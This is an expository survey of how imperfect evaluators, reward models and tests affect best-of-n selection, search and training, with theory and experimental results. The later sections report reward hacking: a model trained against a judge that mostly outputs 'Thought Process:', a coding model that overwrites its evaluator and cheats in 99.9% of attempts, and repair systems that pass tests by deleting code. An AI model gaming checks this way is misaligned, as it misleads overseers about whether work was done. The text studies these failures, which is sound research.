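Searching without a final check is safe, up to a known loss, if the evaluator is never wrong by more than ε on any candidate. Let w again be the candidate with the highest score and b the one with the highest true value. Then

value(w) ≥ score(w) − ε ≥ score(b) − ε ≥ value(b) − 2ε

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because w has the highest score. The winner is therefore at most 2ε worse than the best candidate, which is 0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 10 with ε = 0.2. This bound holds for any number of candidates, however the search finds them and however the errors depend on value.

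No smaller limit holds in general. Suppose b is worth 1 and w is worth 1 − 2ε. If the evaluator underrates b by ε and overrates w by ε, both score 1 − ε and either may be chosen.

The same argument gives a slightly sharper result:

value(b) − value(w) ≤ error(w) − error(b)

Only the difference between the two errors matters, so overrating every answer by 100 points causes no loss. This is similar to A*, where the extra cost was at most the overestimate at a single state on a cheapest path. If the score never exceeds the true value, error(w) is at most 0, so the loss is at most the amount by which the evaluator underrates b, a bound that pessimistic estimates rely on.

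If ε is known, the program can also use the score as a cautious goal test. When an output must be worth at least T, the program can accept only outputs that score at least T + ε. It will then never accept an output worth less than T, though it may reject some that are worth enough. The 2ε limit alone guarantees only that the winner is within 2ε of the best candidate, which may itself be worth less than T.

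It is hard to find an ε that holds for every candidate the search could reach, because a learned model can score any possible text and nobody can check them all. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) derives an upper limit on the loss of best-of-n that also grows with the largest error, so one badly overrated output can make the guarantee almost useless.

### Why a small average error is not enough

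Training makes the average error small, and developers can measure it on a sample of outputs. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study how much protection a small average error gives. They prove that if the root-mean-square error over the original language model's outputs is ε, best-of-n can lose about √n·ε in the worst case, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

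A simple example shows where the square root comes from. Suppose one output in n is overrated by √n·ε and the others are scored exactly. The mean squared error is (1/n) × (√n·ε)² = ε², so the root-mean-square error is ε. Suppose also that the overrated outputs are worth just under √n·ε less than the others, which are all equally good. The overrated outputs then get the highest scores, and for large n there is about a 63% chance that at least one of them is among the n candidates. On a scale from 0 to 1, a root-mean-square error of 0.01 could therefore allow a loss of about 0.1 with 100 candidates and about 0.5 with 2,500.

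Too few candidates are also a problem, because there may be no good one among them. Huang and colleagues therefore find that an intermediate number works best. At that number, the upper bound on the loss shrinks as ε does, but more slowly. They warn that in practice it may be impossible to know, for a given prompt, at what number of candidates the decline begins.

Best-of-n can make an output at most n times as likely as it was under the original model, because each of the n draws has only the original chance of producing it. If the original model produces some behaviour once in a million answers, that behaviour will appear among 100 candidates for about one prompt in 10,000. Reinforcement learning has no such fixed limit, so it can turn a rare behaviour into the usual one.

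*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) derives an upper bound on the loss from such training. The bound depends on the error on the outputs people have labelled and on a coverage factor, which is larger when those outputs are less representative of the ones training could favour. The coverage factor can be arbitrarily large even if all rewards lie within a fixed range, so a low error on the labelled data doesn't by itself limit the loss.

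### Random errors and errors that a search can exploit

The effect of an error also depends on whether it recurs. If an evaluator scores the same output slightly differently each time, averaging several scores removes much of the error. In the normal-distribution case with 100 candidates, averaging four independent scores per candidate would raise the winner's true value from 1.77 to 2.24. But if the evaluator always overrates long answers, averaging doesn't remove that error.

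Random and systematic errors also affect training differently. Random errors push the model in different directions for different outputs and tend to cancel over many updates. A systematic error, such as a bias toward long answers, pushes the model the same way every time, so it learns to write longer answers. A search that builds on its earlier successes can also exploit such a bias repeatedly, whereas a random error that raises one output's score doesn't help the search find another high-scoring output.

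In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) reports on an automated search that rewrote a language model's instructions. A second language model judged, among other things, how well the first one's explanations matched a reference. One rewrite raised the pass rate on this measure from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision at its actual task, identifying defects, did not change. Because the change was in the instructions, it applied to every later input.

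Wahi also points out that moving further from the original model doesn't always do more damage. A large change may lead towards outputs that the evaluator judges correctly, while a small one may be enough to reach nearby outputs that it misjudges.

Some errors in the learned score can slow training even when they don't change which output best-of-n selects. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) considers a bad output that scores above the model's initial average but below the best output. Best-of-n would reject it whenever the best output was among the candidates. During training, however, the model may first move towards the bad output and stay near it for a long time, because it scores better than most of what the model produced before. As long as the model eventually moves away from it, the error mainly adds time, as a bad heuristic does in A*.

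The harm a systematic error does also depends on how capable the system is. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves in a formal model that a sufficiently capable agent maximising an imperfect reward causes a catastrophe, unless its designers have supplied an astronomical amount of information about what they want. It also proves that, however little information they can supply, a sufficiently limited agent can improve on the present situation with some imperfect reward. Both results assume that the agent maximises its expected reward.

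## Experiments that chose among more candidates by a learned score

In theory, choosing from more candidates can help, stop helping or do harm, depending on the evaluator's errors, and experiments have found all three. Some of the clearest evidence comes from machine translation, because researchers there could separate search errors from scoring errors.

### Better search, worse translations

A neural translation system writes a sentence one word at a time. At each position, it assigns a probability to every possible next word and to ending the sentence there. A translation's score is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities assigned to its words and its ending, so the most probable translation under the model has the highest score. There are too many possible translations to check one by one, so most systems use beam search, which extends a fixed number of partial translations (the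 beam size) by one word, keeps the same number of the highest-scoring results, and repeats.

If the output is bad, the search may have missed the highest-scoring translation (a search error), or that translation may itself be bad (a model error). A wider beam can reduce search errors but can't correct model errors.

Before neural translation, statistical systems usually produced better translations with wider beams, though the gains shrank. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, found that neural systems differed. In almost all of the eight language pairs they tested, quality fell once the beam passed a best size, which ranged from 4 for Czech–English to about 30 for English–Romanian. The main reason was that wider beams found shorter translations. Dividing each score by the translation's length moved the best size to between 30 and 50 in most cases,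 but quality still fell beyond that. The problem is usually called the "beam search curse", a name from the 2018 paper *Breaking the Beam Search Curse*.

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, removed search errors. Every added word lowers a translation's score, so the score of a partial translation is an upper limit on the score of anything that continues it. A program can therefore discard a partial translation as soon as its score falls below that of the best complete translation found so far. The same reasoning applies to an admissible heuristic in A*, and it guarantees that the search finds the highest-scoring translation. Stahlberg and Byrne ran this search on 2,169 English sentences with a German translation model. They measured quality with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how closely its wording matches a human translation.

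| Search | Quality (BLEU) | Highest score missed | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam size 1 | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam size 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For 51.8% of the sentences, the highest-scoring translation was empty. This is less surprising given that a translation's probability is the product of its words' probabilities. If a model gives each word of a good 30-word translation a probability of 70%, the whole translation has a probability of 0.7³⁰, or about 0.002%. An empty translation only has to end the sentence at once, so it scores higher even if the model gives that a probability of 0.1%. A narrow search protects users from this error. A beam of size 10 normally drops the empty translation at the first step, because at least ten first words are more probable.

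The problem was worst for sentences longer than 40 word pieces, where the empty translation almost always had the highest score. A larger and better model from a 2018 competition still scored it highest for 25.8% of sentences.

Forbidding the empty translation didn't help much. When Stahlberg and Byrne required at least a quarter of the source sentence's length, many of the highest-scoring translations were still only 30% to 50% as long as the source. The damage came from comparing translations of different lengths, since exact search did no harm when they fixed the length in advance. On the roughly half of the sentences for which this was practical, exact search scored 37.0 at the length beam search had chosen, the same as beam search, and 37.9 at the length of the human translation.

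A better score also made wide beams much less harmful. In *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, Murray and Chiang (2018) widened the beam of a Russian–English system from 10 to 1,000. BLEU fell by more than 20 points, and 37.3% of the outputs were empty. They then added a fixed bonus for each word and tuned its size. With this correction, a beam of 1,000 scored 0.8 BLEU points higher than the original system with a beam of 10, but slightly below the best corrected result.

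In *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Ott, Auli and colleagues traced some of the damage to the training data, where some "translations" were copies of the source sentence. An English–French system produced copies 2.6% of the time with a beam size of 1 and 3.5% with a beam size of 20, because a wider beam was more likely to keep the improbable first word of a copy. On the clean part of the data, wider beams improved quality.

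### Choosing solutions to school mathematics problems

Translation models score their own output, but Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained a separate network, the verifier, to score a language model's solutions. They collected 8,500 school mathematics problems and had the language model write 100 solutions to each training problem. The verifier learned to predict which solutions reached the right final answer. On new problems, the language model wrote many solutions and the verifier picked one.

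Choosing among 100 candidates per problem by the verifier's score raised accuracy about as much as making the language model 30 times larger. Accuracy kept rising up to 400 candidates and then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggested that a larger search eventually finds wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. They used 100 candidates in their other experiments because that gave most of the benefit with a moderate amount of computation.

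Checking solutions against an answer key would have made such a decline impossible, because a correct solution among the first 400 would still match the key after the model had written more.

### A reward model in place of human judges

Measuring how true value changes under heavy selection takes a very large number of judgements, which are expensive to collect from people. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and called its score the gold reward. They had this model compare pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of its choices. They then selected answers by a small model's score and measured how the gold reward changed.

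They measured the amount of selection by how far it moved the distribution of answers away from that of the original language model. The measure, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average logarithm of how many times more likely selection has made an answer. For best-of-n it is

log n − (n − 1)/n

To see why, let u be the share of the original model's answers that score lower than a given answer. Without selection, u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so its density is 1. For the best of n answers, the density is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The logarithm of the ratio of these densities is log n + (n − 1) log u. The average of log u for the best of n answers is −1/n, so the average logarithm of the ratio is log n − (n − 1)/n.

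The formula gives a distance of 1.4 for 10 candidates, 3.6 for 100, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000. It assumes that answers never tie. A language model can write the same answer twice, so for real models the formula is an upper bound, as Wahi points out, citing a proof by Beirami and colleagues.

Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the distance, and the original model's average gold reward set to 0, these curves fitted their results:

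- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to 0 at twice that value. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which takes about 150 candidates. The gold reward returns to its starting level at d = 4, which takes about 24 million. Each further step along the curve takes many more candidates, so best-of-n can pass its peak without much visible harm. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates and then tested it with up to 60,000.

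Larger reward models and more training data raised the gold reward and reduced its later decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. Using a larger language model to write the answers barely changed where the gold reward peaked. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the original model than best-of-n for the same effect, so equal distances don't mean equally strong selection. The two methods' results were more alike when compared at the same learned score, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

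The "gold" standard in these experiments is a large reward model. When the gold reward falls, that model is scoring the selected answers lower while a small reward model scores them higher, and people might agree with either. If both models score the same kind of answer too highly, the shared error looks like an improvement. The gold model's scores may also be wrong for the unusual answers that strong selection turns up. Still, the experiments measure exactly and repeatably how one learned score diverges from another, and Cobbe and colleagues had seen a similar rise and fall in correctness measured against an answer key.

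In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment on a larger scale to find out how much training data matters. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their reward models have 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then used each one to choose from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each reward model, they recorded the highest gold reward reached at any number of candidates.

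This peak grew roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, so each tenfold increase in data added slightly less than the one before. For the smallest reward model, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation and a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, too small a difference to favor either. A formula proportional to M explained only 57.1%.

Aouad and colleagues derive a limit that has this form. In their model, true values are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the average gain from selection can't exceed

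σ·√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

K is the distance from the original language model, and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With 100 candidates, K is 3.6 and the first part of the limit is 2.7σ, slightly above the average gain of 2.51σ from a perfect choice. Once K is larger than the second term, more search can't raise the limit, because the comparisons don't contain enough information about which response is best. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend letting K grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. They leave tests with human preferences to future work.

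### Scoring every step

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only the finished text, so a search can drop bad partial solutions early and continue with better ones. The search relies on the learned score many times before it reaches an answer.

Snell and colleagues compared step-by-step beam search with best-of-n in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024). Beam search did consistently better on harder mathematics questions, but on the easiest ones it got worse as the budget grew, while best-of-n didn't. They suspected that the process reward model was already mostly right about easy questions, so further search mainly amplified its remaining mistakes.

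Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution is right. They compared beam search with plain repeated sampling at the same number of finished solutions. With one solution, beam search had higher coverage, in some settings by more than 20 percentage points. Repeated sampling overtook it at between 4 and 16 solutions in the examples they describe, and was well ahead at 32. The table shows the difference in coverage, in percentage points, for one language model on five levels of competition mathematics. A positive number means that search with a process reward model had higher coverage.

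| Difficulty | 1 finished solution | 32 finished solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +2.5 | −37.8 |

If anything, the comparison favored beam search, which generated eight candidates for every partial solution it kept. Yu and colleagues also looked at why searches failed, using a network that estimates the chance of reaching the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failures, the search at some step discarded every partial solution that could still have succeeded. Takano's cube solver failed in the same way when it kept too few sequences of turns. An exact test of the finished solutions can't fix this, because none of them is correct.

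Coverage doesn't measure the quality of a single chosen answer, which may explain part of the disagreement between the two studies about hard problems. A search can miss some solutions that repeated sampling would have found and still end with a higher proportion of correct answers.

*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compared the answers that each method chose on 23 sets of mathematics problems. Best-of-8 was right 72.7% of the time, the best version of beam search 71.9% and Monte Carlo tree search 71.2%. Neither search method's difference from best-of-8 was statistically significant, but both generated far more text than it did. At least one of eight samples was right for 79.8% of the problems, so for at least 7% of them, the model had written a right solution that best-of-8 did not choose.

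Greedy best-first search did much worse, at 46.0%. In the mathematics experiment, it stopped at the first finished solution it reached, whether right or wrong. Corrêa and colleagues used the same kind of search in their planner, but their search continued until a state passed the goal test.

The scores were also less reliable early in a solution. Their correlation with the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Best-of-8 did best when it used only the last step's score. Cinquin and colleagues tested only one language model and one process reward model, so other pairs may do better.

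In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (March 2026), Dalal, Hallak and colleagues compared two scores in the same beam search, using the same three language models and 5,975 questions in ten subjects. When the score was the probability the language model gave to its own text, increasing the beam size from 1 to 4 lowered accuracy by 5.4 points for one model and 3.9 for another, and hardly changed it for the third. When a process reward model provided the score, the same increase raised accuracy by 8.9, 6.2 and 3.4 points. They could not test beam sizes above 4, so they couldn't see whether the gains would eventually turn into losses.

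Other results also favour more search. In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (2025), best-of-n did best when time was short, but Monte Carlo tree search with a process reward model overtook it given more time. In *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, Joo and Klabjan (2026) improved such searches by an average of 17% to 35% without changing the language model or the reward model. Their program kept a more varied set of partial solutions, which suggests that the usual practice of keeping only the highest-scoring ones had been part of the problem.

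### Coverage and the answer a user receives

Coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sample is correct, can far exceed the accuracy of the chosen answers. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had a model with 8 billion parameters write up to 10,000 solutions to each of 128 competition mathematics problems. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. They also chose a single answer from the samples, with a reward model or by majority vote, and the accuracy of the method that gained most over this range rose from 40.50% to 41.41%. With 10,000 samples, that method picked a wrong answer for more than half of the problems even though a correct one was available.

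The same approach worked far better on programming tasks with automatic tests. On a set of real software problems, one attempt per problem solved 15.9%, and 250 attempts per problem solved 56%. At the time, the best system with a single attempt solved 43%. These figures count a problem as solved if a program passes the tests, but tests can accept a wrong program.

With enough samples, coverage includes every problem the model has any chance of solving. Accuracy after a majority vote depends instead on which answer is most common. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time, one wrong answer 40% of the time, and scattered other answers otherwise. A vote among 100 samples is then right only about 11% of the time, and a vote among 1,000 almost never, while coverage is practically 100% in both cases. Bay and Yearick (2026) describe this effect in *When More Sampling Hurts* and argue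 that a vote has usually settled after a few dozen samples. More samples then only make the result more certain, even when it is wrong.

Reward models don't have this limit, since a good one can give a high score to a rare right answer. How much of the coverage they turn into accuracy depends on how they judge. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) compares judges on a set of software problems. As more programs were proposed, accuracy levelled off early when the judge rated each one on its own, but kept improving when it compared them in pairs. Giving the judge more of the surrounding code also led to better choices from the same proposals.

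*ScaleDiag* (November 2026) reported a similar gap in a quite different task, finding the right place to click on a screen. At least one of eight attempts was right 5.1 to 11.0 percentage points more often than the model's single most likely answer. Choosing the attempt closest to the others changed accuracy by between −1.4 and +0.3 points. This rule uses no learned score, and it fails when only one or two attempts are right, because those are then far from the rest.

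### A robot with a faulty simulator

Unlike a mathematics program, a robot that acts on a bad choice can do physical harm. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) tested best-of-n on a simulated robot arm that has to move objects without touching obstacles or people's hands. At each decision, a trained model proposes n short sequences of movements, and a verifier predicts the result of each with a physics simulator. The verifier's score gives equal weight to safety and progress on the task. The arm carries out the highest-scoring sequence and then plans again.

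The researchers deliberately added errors to the verifier's simulator. In one version, they added random noise, typically about 10 cm along each axis, to the predicted positions of objects. In the other two, the simulated arm reacted too weakly or too strongly to commands. The "perfect" verifier had none of these errors, though it too looked only five steps ahead. The experiment covered 60 cases, each combining a task with a level of difficulty, and the robot attempted each case ten times under every condition.

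| All 60 cases | Completed safely | Broke a safety rule |
|---|---|---|
| One candidate | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| 75 candidates, faulty verifiers | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| 75 candidates, perfect verifier | 49.8% | 4.5% |

Even with the faulty verifiers, 75 candidates were better than one on both measures. The errors removed about half of the possible gain in safe completion and most of the gain in safety. These figures are averages over the three kinds of error. Noise in the positions did the most damage, leaving safe completion at 44.5%, barely above the result with one candidate.

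In some groups of tasks, more candidates made results worse. On the hardest tasks near human hands, with a simulated arm that reacted too strongly, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. Each figure comes from 50 attempts. With 18 attempts per case instead of ten, safe completion still fell, from 77% to 64%, so the drop was probably not just chance. In a soda-can handover task with noise in the positions, the robot succeeded in five of ten attempts with 5 candidates and in one of ten with 75.

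Khattar and colleagues picked these groups after seeing the results, to illustrate the effect, and some of them overlap. The groups show that more search can make a robot perform worse, but not how often. In other groups, performance fell and then recovered, or stayed close to that of the perfect verifier. The predicted score also fell during the drop from 82% to 70%, so that drop is not a simple case of a rising score hiding a falling result.

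A task with a frying pan fits that description better. As the number of candidates increased from 5 to 75, the predicted score of the chosen movements rose from 0.119 to 0.196, while their score in the correct simulator fell from 0.004 to −0.001. The robot almost never completed this task with noisy positions, however many candidates it had, but it reached a 100% success rate with the perfect verifier.

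These verifiers' errors weren't learned from data, so a learned score might fail more or less often. Khattar and colleagues cite a study by Bakshi and Bose from the same month that tested robot planners with rewards learned from human preferences. Planning with such a reward reduced the true result by up to 76%, and choosing the highest-scoring of several actions could be worse than taking a single one.

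Khattar and colleagues also tested whether the robot could avoid harm by first discarding every action that the verifier predicted to be unsafe. They applied this rule to saved decisions from the version with noisy positions. Under the rule, the robot would have chosen 95 actions that broke a safety rule with 5 candidates, and 161 with 75. Part of the increase may come from 268 decisions left out of the 5-candidate count because none of the first five candidates looked safe to the verifier. The verifier had predicted no violation for any of the unsafe actions that remained, so a stricter filter based on the same predictions would also have let them through.

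## Final tests that sometimes accept wrong answers

The robot arm's safety filter was a final test, but it relied on the same faulty simulator as the score it was supposed to check. Many practical tests fall between a filter like that and an exact goal test. Unit tests run a program on a few inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Answer matchers compare a model's final answer with an answer key. If there is no key, a language model may judge the answer. A robot may use a network trained to recognise success from camera images.

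A final test can reject a right answer (a false rejection) or accept a wrong one (a false acceptance). If it makes only false rejections, every answer it accepts is right. Rejecting half of all right answers then doubles the expected number of attempts, so the error lengthens the search, as a bad heuristic does in A*. A false acceptance adds a wrong answer to the solutions.

### How many accepted answers are right

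Let p be the share of a generator's answers that are right. The test accepts a right answer with probability a and a wrong one with probability b. An attempt produces a right answer that passes with probability pa, and a wrong answer that passes with probability (1 − p)b. The share of accepted answers that are right is therefore

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Suppose a test accepts every right answer and only 1% of wrong ones.

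| Right answers among all attempts | Right answers among those accepted | Average attempts until one passes | Average attempts with an exact test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 2 | 2 |
| 1% | 50% | 50 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 9% | 91 | 1,000 |

A test that works very well with a good generator is nearly useless with a bad one. In the last row, the search finishes about eleven times sooner than it would with an exact test, but its answer is usually wrong.

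Sampling until an answer passes doesn't raise the share of accepted answers that are right, because the first answer to pass is a random draw from all the answers the test would accept. The odds that it is right are p/(1 − p) × a/b, so only a better generator or a better test can improve them. False rejections also lower the share when b is above 0, because they give wrong answers more chances to pass. In the middle row, a test that rejected half of the right answers would lower the share from 50% to 34%.

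Tests differ in whether they more often reject right answers or accept wrong ones. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that one rule-based answer matcher rejected 10.4% of right answers on a standard set of mathematics problems and accepted no wrong ones. Matchers often fail on notation, for example by treating 1/2 and 0.5 as different answers. A language model judging the same set accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. At those rates, 71% of the answers it accepted would be right if half of all attempts were right, but only 22% if a tenth were right.

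There are exceptions. One matcher in the survey accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct number was 10,000 or more.

### Sampling programs until the tests pass

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this effect on short Python tasks in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They drew many programs from each language model, kept those that passed the original unit tests, and ran them on a much larger set of tests. They counted a program as right if it passed both sets. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it turned decimals into whole numbers. It failed the larger set but passed the original tests, which contained only whole numbers.

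Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models failed the larger set of tests more often. In many cases, a weak model with unlimited attempts was less accurate than a strong model with one attempt.

More attempts can also raise the share of accepted answers that are wrong across a set of tasks, even though the share stays the same on any one task. Suppose the model is right 50% of the time on half of the tasks and 0.1% of the time on the rest, and its answers are checked with the test in the table. About 3% of the accepted answers are wrong after one attempt per task, but 46% are wrong with unlimited attempts, because every hard task then also ends with an accepted answer, most of them wrong.

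If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 4, the best policy in this example is to give up after four attempts, which earns an average of 0.37 points per task. Trying without limit loses about 1.3 points per task. Stroebl and colleagues found similar limits with real models. With the same ratio of penalty to reward, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared, even when computation was free. With larger penalties, it was sometimes best not to try at all.

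They don't claim to know the right cost for any real application. False acceptances built up much more slowly for some model families than for others.

### Program repair

Automatic program repair had the same problem well before language models. GenProg, an early system, changed faulty C programs until they passed their tests, and its developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 defects. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) found in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* that GenProg had produced correct patches for only 2 of them.

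For 37 of the 55 defects, none of the reported patches even produced the right outputs on the test inputs. Some test scripts checked only whether the program ended with an exit code of 0, which usually means no error occurred, and ignored its output. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a different flaw in the scripts for PHP, where the program under repair was the PHP interpreter and the scripts used the patched interpreter to help decide whether its own tests passed.

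GenProg found these loopholes through blind trial and error. Of its 110 patches that did produce the right outputs on the test inputs, 104 amounted to deleting functionality or returning from a function early. Some patches removed security checks. Qi and colleagues then wrote Kali, a program that could do little except delete code. Kali's patches passed the tests for 27 defects and were correct for 3 of them. GenProg's patches passed the tests for 18.

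They also repaired the test scripts, added tests that exposed the wrong patches, and ran GenProg again on those defects. This time it found no patches, so the user at least knew that the defects were still there.

*Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java (2018)* reports a similar pattern for three other systems. Of their 84 patches that passed the tests, 11 were correct and 61 incorrect. Long and Rinard (2016) explain why in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*. They examined 1,104 sets of possible patches and found that a set typically held at most one correct patch for a defect, while wrong patches that passed every test were often orders of magnitude more common. If a set holds one correct patch and 200 wrong ones that pass, a random choice among them is right about 0.5% of the time. A larger set may include a correct patch for more defects, but it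 also includes more wrong patches that the search can reach first, so some systems found fewer correct patches when they searched a larger set.

Current coding models write far better code, but tests still accept some of their mistakes. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) studied Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues. About a quarter of the model's patches that passed every hidden test were wrong on some other input.

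*SWE-ABS (2026)* strengthened the tests of the same benchmark. It generated tests for code that the existing ones had missed, then wrote plausible wrong patches and added tests to reject them. Wu and colleagues report that the new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed before. Some of these rejections may be errors. In an earlier round, the researchers had to revise or remove the new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks because those tests depended on details of the reference solution.

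Gaps in the tests matter more when a patch is revised until it passes. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which language models revised their patches after seeing the results of automatically generated tests. With one model, revision raised the number of patches that passed these tests from 229 to 251, but the number of those that failed the hidden evaluation also rose, from 50 to 64. The net gain of 22 accepted patches therefore included only 8 that passed the hidden evaluation.

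### Training against the test

The false acceptance rate b is the share of a particular model's wrong answers that the test accepts. Suppose a test accepts any answer that contains a certain phrase, and 1% of a model's wrong answers contain it. Then b is 1%. If developers train the model to pass the test, the model may learn to use the phrase every time, which would raise b to 100% even though the test is the same.

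Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) produced this effect on purpose in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained language models to add and subtract decimals, using an exact checker to which they had added a flaw. One version of the flawed checker also accepted every answer containing the word "python". The model learned to write what looked like Python code, followed by an invented output. Its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under the exact checker.

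When the word was "Certainly", the model began with it and still mostly worked out the sum, so its accuracy levelled off at 64.3% instead of collapsing. A third checker accepted answers that were close to correct, and by about step 50 it was accepting almost every wrong answer. The training method compares several answers to the same question and learns from the differences in their rewards, so once they all passed, the model had little left to learn from.

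False rejections did less harm in these experiments. When the checker rejected correct answers in a particular format, the model stopped using that format and then learned normally. When it rejected correct answers written in English, models learned to answer in Chinese.

The checker's initial error rate was a poor guide to how training would turn out, and training could collapse even if the checker accepted very few wrong answers at first. Egashira and colleagues also compared checkers that accepted wrong answers near the right one. Training collapsed with an asymmetric version but only plateaued with a symmetric version that had a higher error rate.

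Models have also found flaws that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge that was easily swayed by the opening words of an answer. When a model was trained against this judge, 94% of its outputs became the words "Thought Process:". Another model, trained on programming tasks, could overwrite the program that evaluated it. It ended up cheating in 99.9% of its attempts and solving 1.2% of the problems.

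### Why studies of imperfect rewards seem to disagree

Some researchers have found that training works well with a faulty checker, and others have found that faulty rewards ruin it. Differences in the type of error explain much of this disagreement.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts with the simplest case, in which a and b are fixed. If passing earns a reward of 1, right answers earn an average of a and wrong answers an average of b. Training compares answers with one another, so the strength of the signal depends on the difference, a − b. If a is 0.8 and b is 0.2, the signal is 60% as strong as an exact checker's, but it still favors right answers.

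If developers know both rates, they can correct the reward r, which is 1 or 0, by using

(r − b) / (a − b)

instead. With a = 0.7 and b = 0.1, a pass counts as 1.5 and a failure as about −0.17. A right answer then earns 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.17 = 1 on average, and a wrong one earns 0, as they would under an exact checker. The correction assumes that the model can't change b by changing how it writes.

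The errors in Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye's *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) meet that assumption. The researchers trained a model on short programming tasks and sometimes reversed all the test results for a group of answers to the same task. They chose the groups at random each time, so the model could not learn which ones would be affected. Reversing 20% of groups means that 80% of the comparisons push the model in the right direction and 20% in the wrong one, which leaves 60% of the signal on average. The model's score stayed within 1 percentage point of normal training at error rates up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%, though the uncertainty ranges allow for larger losses.

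Training against a real judge in the same study did much more damage. With a 4-billion-parameter language model as the judge, the best score was 0.704, compared with 0.900 for training on the real tests. The score then declined while the judge's ratings kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the best score was 0.871. Plesner and colleagues ran each judge only once, so they can't tell which of a judge's errors mattered.

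*The Verifier is the Curriculum*, by Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), studies training in which a model writes many answers, a test filters them, and the model learns to imitate those that passed. On programming problems, replacing a quarter of the training answers with wrong ones lowered later accuracy by 1.58 percentage points. Throwing away three quarters of the right answers made no measurable difference, as long as enough remained to keep the training set the same size. Generating four times as many candidates raised accuracy by 1.62 points when the test was strict and made no clear difference when it was lax.

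The effect was larger when a model wrote complete video games. A lax test that only opened and closed the project accepted 887 of 888 candidates, but only 73 of those also started without errors. Training on games that passed the strict test raised the share of new games that started without errors from 8.8% to 13.6% after one round and 42.2% after three. After one round of training on games that passed the lax test, the share was 8.6%.

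False rejections did little harm in this setting because a filter only withholds a right answer, and the model can imitate another. In reinforcement learning, a false rejection lowers the reward for a right answer, so the model learns to avoid it. Zhou and colleagues confirmed this by switching to reinforcement learning. When the checker rejected a quarter of right answers, the model's answers during training scored 0.608, against 0.696 with an accurate checker. The effect on new problems was too uncertain to measure.

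Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the model can find and repeat the error. In one study, faulty unit tests inflated the training reward by about 8 points but hardly changed accuracy on new problems, because the model never learned to exploit them. In another, the answer keys contained mistakes that the model tended to make. Its accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong keys grew, and was 9.8 points lower when all of them were wrong.

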